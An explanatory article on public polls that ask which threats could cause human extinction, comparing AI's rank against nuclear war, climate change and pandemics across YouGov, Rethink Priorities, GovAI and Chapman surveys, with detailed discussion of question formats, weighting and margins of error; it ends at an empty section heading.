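# Public polls on which threats could cause human extinction, and where AI ranks

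## What do these polls ask, and how are they run?

Polls on human extinction ask the public which threats could wipe out humanity. The usual candidates are nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic, an asteroid impact and artificial intelligence (AI), though some lists also include alien invasion and zombies. Such lists predate the current interest in AI. YouGov (2022), a commercial polling company, for example, compared British answers from before and after the coronavirus outbreak. Attention turned to AI in the spring of 2023, when more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, then published a one-sentence statement that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters in the United States asked about AI and extinction within weeks of both the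 letter and the statement.

### Extinction and catastrophe, likelihood and concern

Extinction means the death of every human being. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would still leave some 800 million alive. Writers on the subject also use "existential risk", a broader term that includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover. YouGov asked Americans about "human extinction" in one poll and "the end of the human race on Earth" in another, and defined neither phrase. A respondent who ticks nuclear war may be thinking of ruined cities and famine rather than the death of everyone, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

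Thinking a threat is likely is also different from being concerned about it. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens how likely nine possible causes of human extinction were and how concerned they were about each. 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned that it would. Presumably some believers expect such an end but do not dread it.

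Answers to "How concerned are you?" are the harder of the two to interpret, because people may take the question to be about how probable the event is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities, an American think tank that polls the public on AI, pointed this out in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023). They therefore asked separately how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72% of American adults worried only a little or not at all.

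Some polls ask how likely a threat is to cause human extinction without setting a time limit, so a respondent can call it "likely" while thinking of the very distant future. The time limit can change the answers considerably. Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and that 22% thought so when the limit was 50 years.

### Four ways to compare threats

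Pollsters compare threats in four main ways. The sample questions below are simplified, and the last column explains what a published figure of 40% means.

| Format | Sample question | What 40% means |
|---|---|---|
| Rating question | "How likely is it that a pandemic will end the human race?" (repeated for each threat) | 40% of people call this threat likely, whatever they think of the others |
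| Pick-list question | "Which of these could most likely cause extinction? Choose up to three." | 40% put this threat among their choices |
| Open question | "Name three things that could wipe out humanity." | 40% thought of this threat unaided and wrote it down |
| Numerical probability | "What is the percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100?" | The average or middle respondent puts the chance at 40% |

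Some pollsters also ask whether AI could destroy humanity but don't mention any other threat. These questions can use words or numbers, but on their own they don't show how AI compares with other threats.

Two American polls from April 2023 show how much the question format affects the results. In YouGov's rating poll of April 7–11, 70% of respondents said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44% said so of AI. On April 14, Elsey and Moss asked people to choose the single most likely cause from a short list. They estimated that 42% of adults would choose nuclear war and 4% would choose AI. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in three days. Many people can think a threat is plausible while very few think it is the most likely, and a pick-one question measures only the second judgment. That is why the figure for AI was eleven times as high in the rating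 poll, while the figure for nuclear war was less than twice as high.

In a rating question, respondents can give every threat a high score. The shares who were at least somewhat concerned about each of YouGov's nine threats add up to 418%, so the average respondent was concerned about roughly four of them. One in ten was concerned about all nine. In a pick-list question with a limit of three choices, the threats compete for places. The shares cannot add up to more than 300%, and in practice they fall well short because many people use only one or two choices. Someone's fear of AI can double without changing their answer if three other threats still worry them more. AI can also gain a place just because another threat has lost one. In a later British survey that asked for three causes, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to mention AI the most. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British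 public perception of existential risks*, suggested that these voters may have had a choice left over because they seldom named climate change.

Long lists also require people to weigh all the options together, and those with little motivation may settle for an answer that is good enough, according to the political science site Good Authority, which draws on work by the Pew Research Center. Inattentive respondents also tend to choose options near the top. Pollsters can spread that error across the options by shuffling their order, which YouGov says it often does.

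An open question avoids suggesting threats to people, but it misses any that don't come to mind. This effect can be large even on a familiar subject. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five options, 58% chose it, compared with 35% who named it without a list. Researchers also have to sort the written answers into categories, and where they draw the boundaries affects the totals. In the British survey, Elsey and Moss counted "robots" as AI but counted general references to technology separately. They used a language model to sort the answers first, then checked its work by hand.

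Only the numerical format gives answers in the same unit as an expert forecast. Rethink Priorities (2023) used it in June 2023, asking for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It cautioned that respondents may not grasp what their percentages imply, and that the wording and answer options could easily sway their answers.

### Opt-in panels and weighting

Most of these polls use online opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys for small rewards. YouGov gives its panelists points they can exchange for money or the equivalent. Rethink Priorities recruited participants for its June 2023 poll through Prolific, a similar platform, and paid them £0.60 for about four minutes. It described the questionnaire only as a survey about current attitudes, to avoid attracting too many people with a special interest in AI.

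For a probability sample, the pollster starts from a list that covers the population, such as postal addresses, and draws from it at random. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, and nobody can volunteer. Opt-in pollsters have to imitate this by other means. YouGov (2026) describes a method called sample matching, in which the company draws a random target sample from the population, then searches its panel for one or more people who resemble each member of that sample on a large set of recorded characteristics.

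Weighting corrects imbalances that remain in the sample. If there are too few young men, for example, each one counts as more than one person. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,128 American adult citizens on August 14–16, 2025, and weighted them by gender, age, race, education, region, party identification, voter registration and past voting. The smallest weight was 0.052 and the largest 5.115, so one respondent counted about 98 times as much as another. Extreme weights can distort results. *How our surveys work*, a guide by the American magazine The Argument to its own polling, describes a 2016 election tracker that greatly overstated Donald Trump's support among Black voters because of a single participant, whose weight was at times 30 times the average.

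Weighting cannot correct for a difference that the pollster has not measured. If people who join panels are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age, education and politics, their views on AI may differ too. When Rethink Priorities tried a weighting that included how often people used the internet, its June 2023 estimates hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but online polls cannot reach people who are almost never online.

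Some panel members do not answer honestly. In a Pew study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four. Removing that 18% nearly eliminated the people who said yes to almost everything. Matching respondents to voter records made the problem worse, mainly because it threw out honest people who had declined to give their names. Mercer also notes that checks for people who answer too fast or keep giving the same answer miss most bogus respondents. YouGov uses both checks and also looks at devices, locations and the consistency of a panelist's answers, so the 18% is not an estimate for its panel.

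Bogus answers distort a poll most when few people hold the view being measured. People who say yes at random barely change the result for a view that half the country holds, but they can multiply the apparent support for one that 2% hold. They also distort results by age, because bogus respondents often claim to be young. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes a 2023 poll using YouGov's opt-in panel in which a sizeable share of young Americans seemed to deny the Holocaust. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel, very few did. A striking figure for adults under 30 therefore needs more support than one opt-in poll.

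Researchers disagree about whether AI programs now fill in many surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that recent warnings of "AI contamination" are exaggerated. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. AI probably produced about 1% of the written answers in Mercer's data, which are from November 2024, not counting any that were too subtle to detect.

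### The margin of error

Even an honest random sample differs a little from the population by chance. The margin of error is the range around a result within which chance alone would place it 95 times in 100. ABC News gives the standard calculation in its polling guidelines. For a share p among n respondents it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's result and the truth. 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so pollsters normally publish the margin at 0.5. For YouGov's 1,128 respondents in August 2025, it is ±2.9 points.

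YouGov published a margin of ±3.8 points because uneven weights make a result depend on fewer people. The adjustment for this is called the design effect. When the weights average one, it is the average of their squares, which equals one plus the square of their standard deviation. In this poll the standard deviation was 0.851, so the design effect was 1 + 0.851², or about 1.72. It multiplies the variance, so the margin grows by its square root, about 1.31, from 2.9 to 3.8. The 1,128 weighted interviews are therefore about as precise as 654 unweighted ones. The same calculation gives the ±3.9 in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a poll of 1,101 people from the following month. The "approximately 3%" that YouGov gave for its April 2023 rating poll fits the formula without the adjustment. With weights as uneven as those of August 2025, that margin would have been about 4%.

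The margin of error is narrower for smaller shares. If 15% of respondents choose a threat in a poll like the one of August 2025, the margin is about ±2.7 points. Because two such polls would both have errors, the threat's share would have to change by about 4 points between them before chance became an unlikely explanation. Results for subgroups are much less certain. Only 216 respondents in August 2025 were 65 or older, and the margin for them is nearly ±9 points if their weights vary as much as everyone else's.

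This arithmetic assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel lacks. At a conference in May 2026, the pollster Gary Langer quoted the view of AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading" (Langer, 2026). AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) allows measures of precision for such samples only if the pollster defines them and explains the model behind them in detail. YouGov says that its margin covers sampling variability but not errors from question wording or from who agrees to take surveys. The ±3.8 is best read as a minimum, which makes it much more useful for dismissing small differences than for proving that a result is right.

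### Who runs the polls

Commercial pollsters produce the longest series. YouGov's *Methodology* distinguishes surveys for clients, who decide whether and how to publish the results, from those that its own editorial staff run for the public. Clients can therefore withhold unwelcome results. The editorial polls have no such filter, but they also advertise the company, which gives it a reason to choose subjects that attract readers, such as the end of the world.

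Research groups ask more detailed questions and often have a stake in the subject. Rethink Priorities works closely with foundations and non-profits, and its British report says the findings bear on how "we should engage in outreach about AI risk". Rethink Priorities paid for its June 2023 poll itself. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of threats to human survival, has surveyed Americans and Dutch people to study how well messages about AI risk work. University psychologists also study beliefs about the end of the world, but they are more interested in how those beliefs affect people. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports that one team found a third of those surveyed expect the world to end within their lifetimes.

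A group that wants action on AI risk can use almost any poll result, citing a high figure as a sign that voters would back regulation or a low one as a sign that the public needs to hear more. Groups also use polls they did not run. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that ranks AI among the most pressing problems, wrote up YouGov's 2023 findings in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023). The charity also called some of the public's other fears "off base", arguing that climate change and asteroids are very unlikely to kill everyone.

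None of this shows that anyone has distorted a result, and the groups with a stake often publish the most about their methods. The best safeguard against distortion is the full questionnaire. AAPOR asks pollsters to disclose the exact wording of each question they report, and anything earlier in the survey that might have influenced the answers. YouGov's August 2025 release contains 11 questions and a note that it left out 66 others. Most of those probably had nothing to do with AI or extinction, but readers cannot check which ones came before the published questions.

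## Where does AI rank when people rate each threat separately?

When YouGov revised a short poll about AI in April 2023, much of what it changed was the order of the questions. On April 3 it had asked 20,810 American adults how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, then whether they supported a six-month pause in some AI development, and finally how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The question about a pause mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Respondents were therefore asked about extinction right after reading a warning about AI, and the last question seemed to presuppose that AI could kill everyone. YouGov (2023) reported that 46% were at least somewhat concerned. After feedback in the press and on social media, YouGov ran a new poll within days that compared AI with eight other threats.

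### How YouGov redesigned the poll

YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens for the new poll on April 7–11. It first asked how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked about nine specific threats, chosen partly from answers to an open question in an earlier poll. Respondents said how likely a threat was to end humanity before they said how concerned they were about it, and anyone who answered "impossible" skipped the question about concern. YouGov dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after the extinction questions.

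One in ten respondents called extinction from AI impossible and were not asked how concerned they were about it. The published figures for concern cover the whole sample, so these people count as not concerned. Of all respondents, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%, or about 51% of those who were asked.

The total is the same as on April 3, which is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov made all the changes at once and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the warning about AI should have lowered concern, while reading about extinction in general first may have raised it. YouGov could have separated these effects by giving different versions of the poll to randomly chosen groups, but it did this only for the question about a pause. Support for a pause was 57% among people who read no arguments, 61% among those who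 read the technology leaders' warning, and 60% among those who read the warning and a reply from critics. Each version went to only about 330 people, so differences this small could easily be chance. Still, the warning barely changed support for a pause, so it probably did not add much to fears of extinction either.

### AI's place by concern and by likelihood

The table gives the share of respondents who were at least somewhat concerned about each threat, and the share who thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

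| Threat | Concerned | Rank by concern | Likely | Rank by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 1= | 70% | 1 |
| World war | 66% | 1= | 67% | 2 |
| Pandemic | 53% | 3 | 56% | 4 |
| Climate change | 52% | 4 | 53% | 5 |
| AI | 46% | 5 | 44% | 7 |
| Act of God | 42% | 6 | 62% | 3 |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 7 | 50% | 6 |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 8 | 36% | 8 |
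| Alien invasion | 25% | 9 | 25% | 9 |

YouGov's article on the poll gives six of the nine likelihood figures. The other three figures, for a pandemic, climate change and an asteroid, come from *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown*, by the radio station 98 Rock. That article lists all nine, and its other six figures match YouGov's.

AI ranks fifth by concern and seventh by likelihood, although its share hardly differs between the two. It drops two places because an act of God and an asteroid overtake it. The other seven threats are in the same order in both rankings.

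An act of God is also the hardest item to interpret. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents took the phrase literally or figuratively. The radio station lists the item as "Armageddon or an act of God", and if respondents saw those words, many of them probably had the biblical end of the world in mind. World war and nuclear weapons overlap, since a war that killed everyone would presumably be a nuclear one. With those two items merged and the act of God left out, AI ranks fourth out of seven by concern and fifth by likelihood. AI therefore stays near the middle, but its exact rank depends on how the pollster divides up the other threats.

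Chance could also account for some of the smaller gaps. When the same people rate two threats, the margin of error for the gap between them is

1.96 × √((d − g²)/n)

Here g is the gap, d is the share of respondents who are concerned about one of the two threats but not the other, and n is the number of respondents. AI is four points ahead of an act of God on concern. If d were 30%, the margin of error for that gap would be 3.4 points, or about 4.4 with weights as uneven as those in YouGov's August 2025 poll, so AI could actually rank sixth. AI trails climate change by six points on concern and an asteroid by six points on likelihood, and those gaps are harder to attribute to chance.

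### Does "concerned" just mean "likely"?

Elsey and Moss objected that YouGov's wording, "How concerned are you?", mixes up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of ending humanity might still say they are very concerned, meaning that it would be terrible. If many people answered like that, the 46% would overstate how many take the threat seriously.

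In a rough comparison of the two rankings, concern appears to depend more on how likely people think a threat is than on how bad it would be. Every question was about the end of the human race, so if concern depended only on severity, all nine threats should have scored about the same, but the scores ran from 25% to 66%. If concern depended only on probability, the two rankings should have been identical, and they nearly are. The exceptions are the act of God and the asteroid, where the share of the sample who called the threat likely was 20 and 13 points higher, respectively, than the share who were concerned about it.

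Timing may explain why AI ranks above an asteroid by concern but below it by likelihood. Half the respondents called human extinction from an asteroid at least somewhat likely, although the philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours cites, puts the chance at about one in a million. Some respondents may be wrong about asteroids, but others may have meant that a large one is bound to hit the Earth eventually, which is no reason to worry now. People who expect AI to end humanity may be thinking of something much sooner, but YouGov did not ask when people expected each threat to strike.

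Two features of the test would make the rankings look more alike than people's real views are. Respondents rated a threat's likelihood before their concern about it, and some may have chosen the second answer to be consistent with the first. The screening question also kept anyone from calling a threat impossible and then saying they were concerned about it.

The objection damages the 46% figure more than it damages AI's fifth place. If the thought of extinction adds ten points to concern about every threat, all nine figures are too high but their order is unchanged. AI is also the only threat that more people were concerned about (46%) than thought likely (44%), so at least 2% of respondents were concerned about AI without calling it likely. The true share could be as high as 46%, which is everyone who was concerned, because 56% of respondents did not call extinction from AI likely and only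 10% of respondents called it impossible. Readers could work out the true share only if YouGov published how the same people answered both questions.

Many of these people probably said they were "concerned" because they consider the subject serious, not because they feel anxious about it. In the Rethink Priorities poll of April 14, no more than 28% of American adults worried more than a little in daily life about harm of any kind from AI, while 46% told YouGov they were concerned about it ending the human race.

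### Differences by age and use of AI

Among adults under 30, 60% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not differ by age. If about two-thirds of each age group were concerned about nuclear weapons, AI ranked behind nuclear weapons by about six points among the youngest adults and 36 points among the oldest.

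Younger people are more concerned about most of the threats listed, so AI's rank may be much the same in every age group. YouGov found age gaps about as large as the one for AI for climate change, asteroids, an act of God, alien invasion and a global inability to have children. Young adults were also more than twice as likely as the oldest to be concerned about human extinction in general (62% compared with 29%), so much of the age gap on AI probably has little to do with AI in particular. Bogus respondents posing as young people may add to the gap, and they would raise concern about aliens as readily as concern about AI.

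People who used AI tools were also more concerned about AI ending humanity. Among those who used them somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups hardly differed on nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. One explanation is that using the tools convinces people that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Another is that frequent users in April 2023 were mostly young, and young people were more concerned about most of the threats. The second explanation fits better, because non-users were also less concerned about some of the other threats.

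### The 2018 survey of global risks

AI ranked lower in an American survey from 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, designed the survey, and YouGov began the fieldwork in June. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* compares AI with 14 other "global risks", which the survey defined as events or conditions that could have a "significant negative impact" on at least 10% of the world's population. Most of the 14 are much less drastic than extinction. The AI item described intended or unintended consequences of AI that cause widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment, so a respondent could have answered with mass unemployment in mind.

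Each of the 2,000 respondents rated five risks chosen at random, and 573 of them rated AI. Respondents rated how likely each risk was to happen within 10 years by choosing one of seven bands, from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%", and the researchers treated each answer as the middle of its band. Respondents rated the size of the impact on five levels, from minimal (scored 0) to catastrophic (scored 4). GovAI's *Appendix B* gives both scales, and the averages below come from *Appendix C*.

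| Risk | Average likelihood within 10 years | Average impact (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather events | 65% | 2.73 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
| Large-scale involuntary migration | 57% | 2.65 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Global recession | 56% | 2.61 |
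| Failure of regional or global governance | 55% | 2.46 |
| Water crises | 54% | 2.90 |
| Food crises | 52% | 2.76 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |

In 2018, AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest likelihood, and only the failure to address climate change had a lower average impact rating. But opinions about AI were sharply split. About 28% of the people who rated it gave it less than a 20% chance of causing widespread harm within a decade, and another 28% gave it more than 60%. Opinions about its impact varied as much. Fifteen percent said it would be catastrophic, which was fairly typical for the list and about the same share as for a global recession or a conflict between major countries. AI's average impact rating was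 lower than theirs because 22% thought the impact would be minimal or minor, compared with 9% for a recession and 6% for a conflict. Another 15% said they did not know.

GovAI warned against taking the probabilities literally. Added together, the averages imply that about eight of the 15 risks would strike within 10 years, each harming at least a tenth of humanity. GovAI suggested that people may believe the world is in a worse state than it is, or may have favored the middle of the scale (40–60%). An answer of 50% may therefore mean little more than "I'm not sure". The order of the risks is more informative than the percentages, because people rated them all on the same scale.

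GovAI suggested that AI ranked low either because Americans didn't see it as a serious global risk or because they expected the danger to come later than the 10 years in the question. In support of the second explanation, 12% said elsewhere in the survey that machines with very advanced abilities would have an "extremely bad" effect, "possibly human extinction". Someone with that view could still have rated AI as a minor risk for the coming decade. If YouGov's later question about extinction set no deadline for the individual threats, it would have picked up that long-term fear.

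AI moved from joint last out of 15 in 2018 to seventh out of nine in 2023 because the two surveys listed different threats. The only threats below AI in YouGov's likelihood ranking were alien invasion and a global inability to have children, and GovAI had not asked about either. In both surveys, people thought AI was less likely than war, disease or climate change to do the harm in question. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but as far as these rankings can show, AI had still not overtaken any of those threats by April 2023.

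### More recent surveys

*U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, from the American research organisation RAND, covers a shorter list: harms from AI, asteroids and comets, severe changes to the Earth's climate, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The list leaves out aliens and acts of God, which could change AI's rank if included. RAND's summary describes the six threats as possible global catastrophes, which need not mean extinction, and does not rank them. RAND (2024) had already assessed the risks of the same six threats for the US Department of Homeland Security, to help the country's emergency management agency respond to a law on global catastrophic risks.

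AI ranks much higher in a recent survey of everyday and political fears. Chapman University in California has asked Americans about their fears since 2014. Its *CSAF Wave 11 Methodology Report* (2025) describes the 2025 round as an online survey of 1,015 adults. In the 2026 results, AI entered the top ten for the first time, with 51.9% worried about its effects, according to the Greek news site Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026). Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism. Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (2026) adds that AI also outranked the fear of a loved one dying. Fear of corrupt politicians remained in first place.

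In YouGov's 2023 poll, by contrast, concern about climate change was six points higher than concern about AI. The order may have changed because AI now frightens people more, but Chapman's respondents were thinking about politics and the economy, where AI's effects may feel closer than those of a warming climate. A person can fear AI's effect on elections and still think that climate change is more likely to end humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 about AI as a potential threat to human survival. That figure doesn't show AI's rank, since concern about nuclear war or pandemics may have risen as well. Only a repeat of YouGov's nine ratings would show whether AI has moved up.

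In Chapman's survey, people who used AI daily were less afraid of it, according to the Japanese site カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), whereas YouGov's frequent users in 2023 were much more concerned than non-users. The surveys asked about different harms, so the relationship between use and fear may not have reversed. The users have probably changed too. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, people who often used AI tools were early adopters. By 2026, AI had become routine for many people, and those most afraid of it may have been avoiding it.

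## Where does AI rank when people must choose from a list?

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American adult citizens which threats, if any, were most likely to cause human extinction, and let them choose up to three from a list of 11. AI came fifth, chosen by 16%. When YouGov repeated the question with the same list in late September, AI came seventh, chosen by 12% of 1,101 people.

| Threat | August 14–16, 2025 | September 25–27, 2025 |
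|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 34% | 35% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 26% |
| Meteor or asteroid | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% |
| Volcano or tsunami | 15% | 15% |
| Religious apocalypse | 12% | 14% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 7% |
| Solar flare | 7% | 9% |
| Zombie apocalypse | 3% | 2% |
| Alien invasion | 2% | 2% |
| Other | 5% | 7% |
| Don't know | 10% | 14% |

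The question set no time limit. The option for AI read "Robots / artificial intelligence", so some of the people who chose it may have been thinking of robots in films.

### Is AI really in fifth place?

Whether chance could explain the gap between two threats depends partly on how many people chose one of them but not the other. YouGov does not publish that number. It cannot exceed the sum of the two shares, though, and it equals the sum if nobody chose both. For an asteroid (22%) and AI (16%), the sum is 38%. The formula for the gap between two threats in the same poll then gives

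1.96 × √((0.38 − 0.06²)/1,128) = 0.036

or 3.6 points. Multiplying by 1.31 to allow for YouGov's uneven weights raises the margin to 4.7 points. The actual gap is six points, so even on this least favourable assumption AI probably does rank below an asteroid. The table repeats the calculation for AI and the threats nearest to it.

| Threat compared with AI (16%) | Gap | Widest possible margin |
|---|---|---|
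| Pandemic (26%) | 10 points | 4.9 points |
| Asteroid (22%) | 6 points | 4.7 points |
| Volcano or tsunami (15%) | 1 point | 4.3 points |
| Religious apocalypse (12%) | 4 points | 4.0 points |
| The bees dying out (11%) | 5 points | 4.0 points |

AI's one-point lead over a volcano or tsunami is too small to show a real difference. It is unclear whether its lead over a religious apocalypse is real, because YouGov rounds its figures to whole numbers and the true gap could be little more than three points. On the August figures alone, AI could rank fifth, sixth or seventh. Nuclear war and climate change are clearly first and second, but the order of a pandemic and an asteroid is uncertain.

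The September poll supports this reading. AI fell four points, but chance alone would normally produce a change of up to 3.8 points between two polls of this size, so opinion may not have changed. Averaged over the two polls, a volcano or tsunami has 15%, AI 14% and a religious apocalypse 13%. An asteroid is well ahead at about 23%, and the bees are behind at 9%. So AI is best described as tied for fifth with the volcano or tsunami and the religious apocalypse.

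The question's position also changed between the two polls. In August it came first among the published questions, before any about AI. In September it followed ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, because some people had predicted that the Rapture (the moment when, in some Christian teaching, believers are taken up to heaven) would happen on September 23. Those questions may have brought a religious apocalypse to mind, but the share of people choosing it rose by only two points, which could easily be due to chance.

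Both polls predate the 2026 surveys in which AI rose in the ranking of Americans' everyday fears, so AI may have moved up this list as well.

### The British series since 2016

YouGov has asked British adults the same question for longer. It first surveyed 1,581 people on September 11–12, 2016, according to *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* (Field, 2016), an entry in the database British Religion in Numbers. The table shows the share who put each threat among their choices. A dash means the published accounts give no figure.

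| Date | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Robots or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 38% | 31% | 27% | 5% |
| January 2022 | 43% | 42% | 30% | 7% |
| After the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 61% | 41% | – | 7% |
| May 31–June 1, 2023 | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
| January 2025 | 62% | – | – | – |

The third row combines two YouGov reports. In March 2022, YouGov reported that nuclear war had jumped to 61% since Russia invaded Ukraine, while every other cause was "effectively unchanged". YouGov (2023) gives AI's share as 7% in "February 2022" and calls AI the only threat to have gained in the following 15 months. YouGov must have been comparing 2023 with the survey taken after the invasion, because nuclear war's 55% in 2023 was below that survey's 61% but above the 43% from January 2022.

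AI's two-point rise between 2016 and January 2022 could be chance. The ten-point rise by 2023 is too large to be chance, because the margin of error for a change between samples of this size is under three points, even with weights as uneven as those in the American poll. In January 2022, AI tied with a solar flare for seventh place out of ten, according to the full results in YouGov (2022). A share of 17% would have put it sixth on that list, just ahead of the option about bees.

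Some of the 5% who chose AI in 2016 may not have meant it. In the same survey, 2% chose a zombie outbreak and 2% an alien invasion, which suggests a few people were joking or clicking carelessly. If a similar number chose AI for the same reasons, serious concern about AI grew more than the published figures show.

The 2023 survey took place just after the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction, and about six months after ChatGPT came out, so it may have caught a temporary peak. News can move these figures quickly. The share choosing nuclear war rose by 18 points within weeks of the invasion. The share choosing a pandemic, however, rose by only three points between 2016 and January 2022, even though the coronavirus had killed millions of people in between. YouGov put that difference down to the margin of error. Perhaps some people concluded that humanity can survive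 a pandemic. In January 2022, 19% said the response to the coronavirus had made them more confident that humanity would survive a threat of extinction, and 25% said it had made them less confident.

The share of Britons who chose AI as a possible cause of extinction more than doubled, while the share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%. Those who chose AI in 2023 therefore did not necessarily expect extinction soon.

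#### Did the list of options change?

The list did change slightly. A zombie outbreak was an option in 2016 but is not in the January 2022 tables. The keywords in *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government* (Field, 2023) suggest that it was an option again by 2023. An extra option can only take choices away from AI, so its return cannot explain why AI gained ten points.

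The wording of the AI option appears to have stayed the same. YouGov's 2023 article gives the 2016 option as "robots/artificial intelligence". Christian Today's *Why A Zombie Invasion Is More Likely Than A Religious Apocalypse* described it as "a robot uprising", which sounds more like science fiction, but this was probably the writer's paraphrase.

#### Readings after 2023

YouGov asked 2,225 British adults about the causes of extinction again on January 20–21, 2025 (Field, 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). *A wake up call for the world* (2025), by the British group Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reports that 62% thought nuclear war would be the most likely cause, up 19 points since 2022. That increase is measured from January 2022, and the increase since the survey after the invasion is one point.

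The 62% who chose nuclear war could pick up to three threats, according to Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, so some of them may have thought another threat was more likely. Shawcroft is vice chair of CND's London branch. Neither article gives the figure for AI, so we can't tell from them whether AI kept its gains from 2023.

### One choice among five threats

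Rethink Priorities' American poll of April 14, 2023 allowed each respondent only one choice. Elsey and Moss recruited 2,523 adults through Prolific and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed two attention checks. They then used multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate national opinion. They modeled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, predicted the answers of each type of person, and averaged the predictions, weighting each type by its share of the American population.

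Elsey and Moss estimated that 42% of adults would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the report (Rethink Priorities, 2023) gives two more figures, 27% for climate change and 9% for an asteroid. These five add up to 90%, so the other 10% presumably named another cause or had no opinion.

AI's last place is unlikely to be due to chance. Respondents could choose only one threat, and 8% chose a pandemic while 4% chose AI. With 2,444 respondents, the margin of error for that four-point gap is 1.4 points, before any allowance for the modelling. Even twice that margin would be smaller than the gap.

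#### How a single choice hides second places

A poll that lets people choose only one threat records only which threat they put first. AI came last at 4%, and it would still have done so if everyone who chose nuclear war or climate change had considered AI the next most likely cause, which would have put AI in the top two for 73% of people. The results would also have been the same if nobody else had considered AI at all. One of the poll's researchers made this point in reply to the comment, saying that AI could be many people's second choice.

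YouGov's question lets people choose up to three threats, so it is a rough test of where AI ranks against the others. The table compares the two polls on the five threats that appear in both.

| Threat | One choice, April 2023 | Up to three choices, August 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42% | 55% | 1.3 times |
| Climate change | 27% | 34% | 1.3 times |
| Asteroid | 9% | 22% | 2.4 times |
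| Pandemic | 8% | 26% | 3.3 times |
| AI | 4% | 16% | 4 times |

AI's share is four times as high in the second poll, the largest proportional increase of the five. If 4% of Americans still considered AI the most likely cause in 2025, about three-quarters of those who chose it picked it as their second or third choice. The comparison is rough because the polls were 28 months apart and used different lists and samples. Some of the increase may come from the attention AI received after April 2023, as the British series suggests.

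The same figures show that AI is not most people's second choice, since far more than 16% would otherwise have chosen it when they had three choices. The share choosing a pandemic also rose more than the share choosing AI (18 percentage points compared with 12), so a pandemic probably had more hidden support in 2023.

Among these five threats, AI also ranked at or near the bottom in the ratings YouGov collected in April 2023. It had the lowest figure for likelihood and the second lowest for concern, above only an asteroid.

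### How the list affects AI's place

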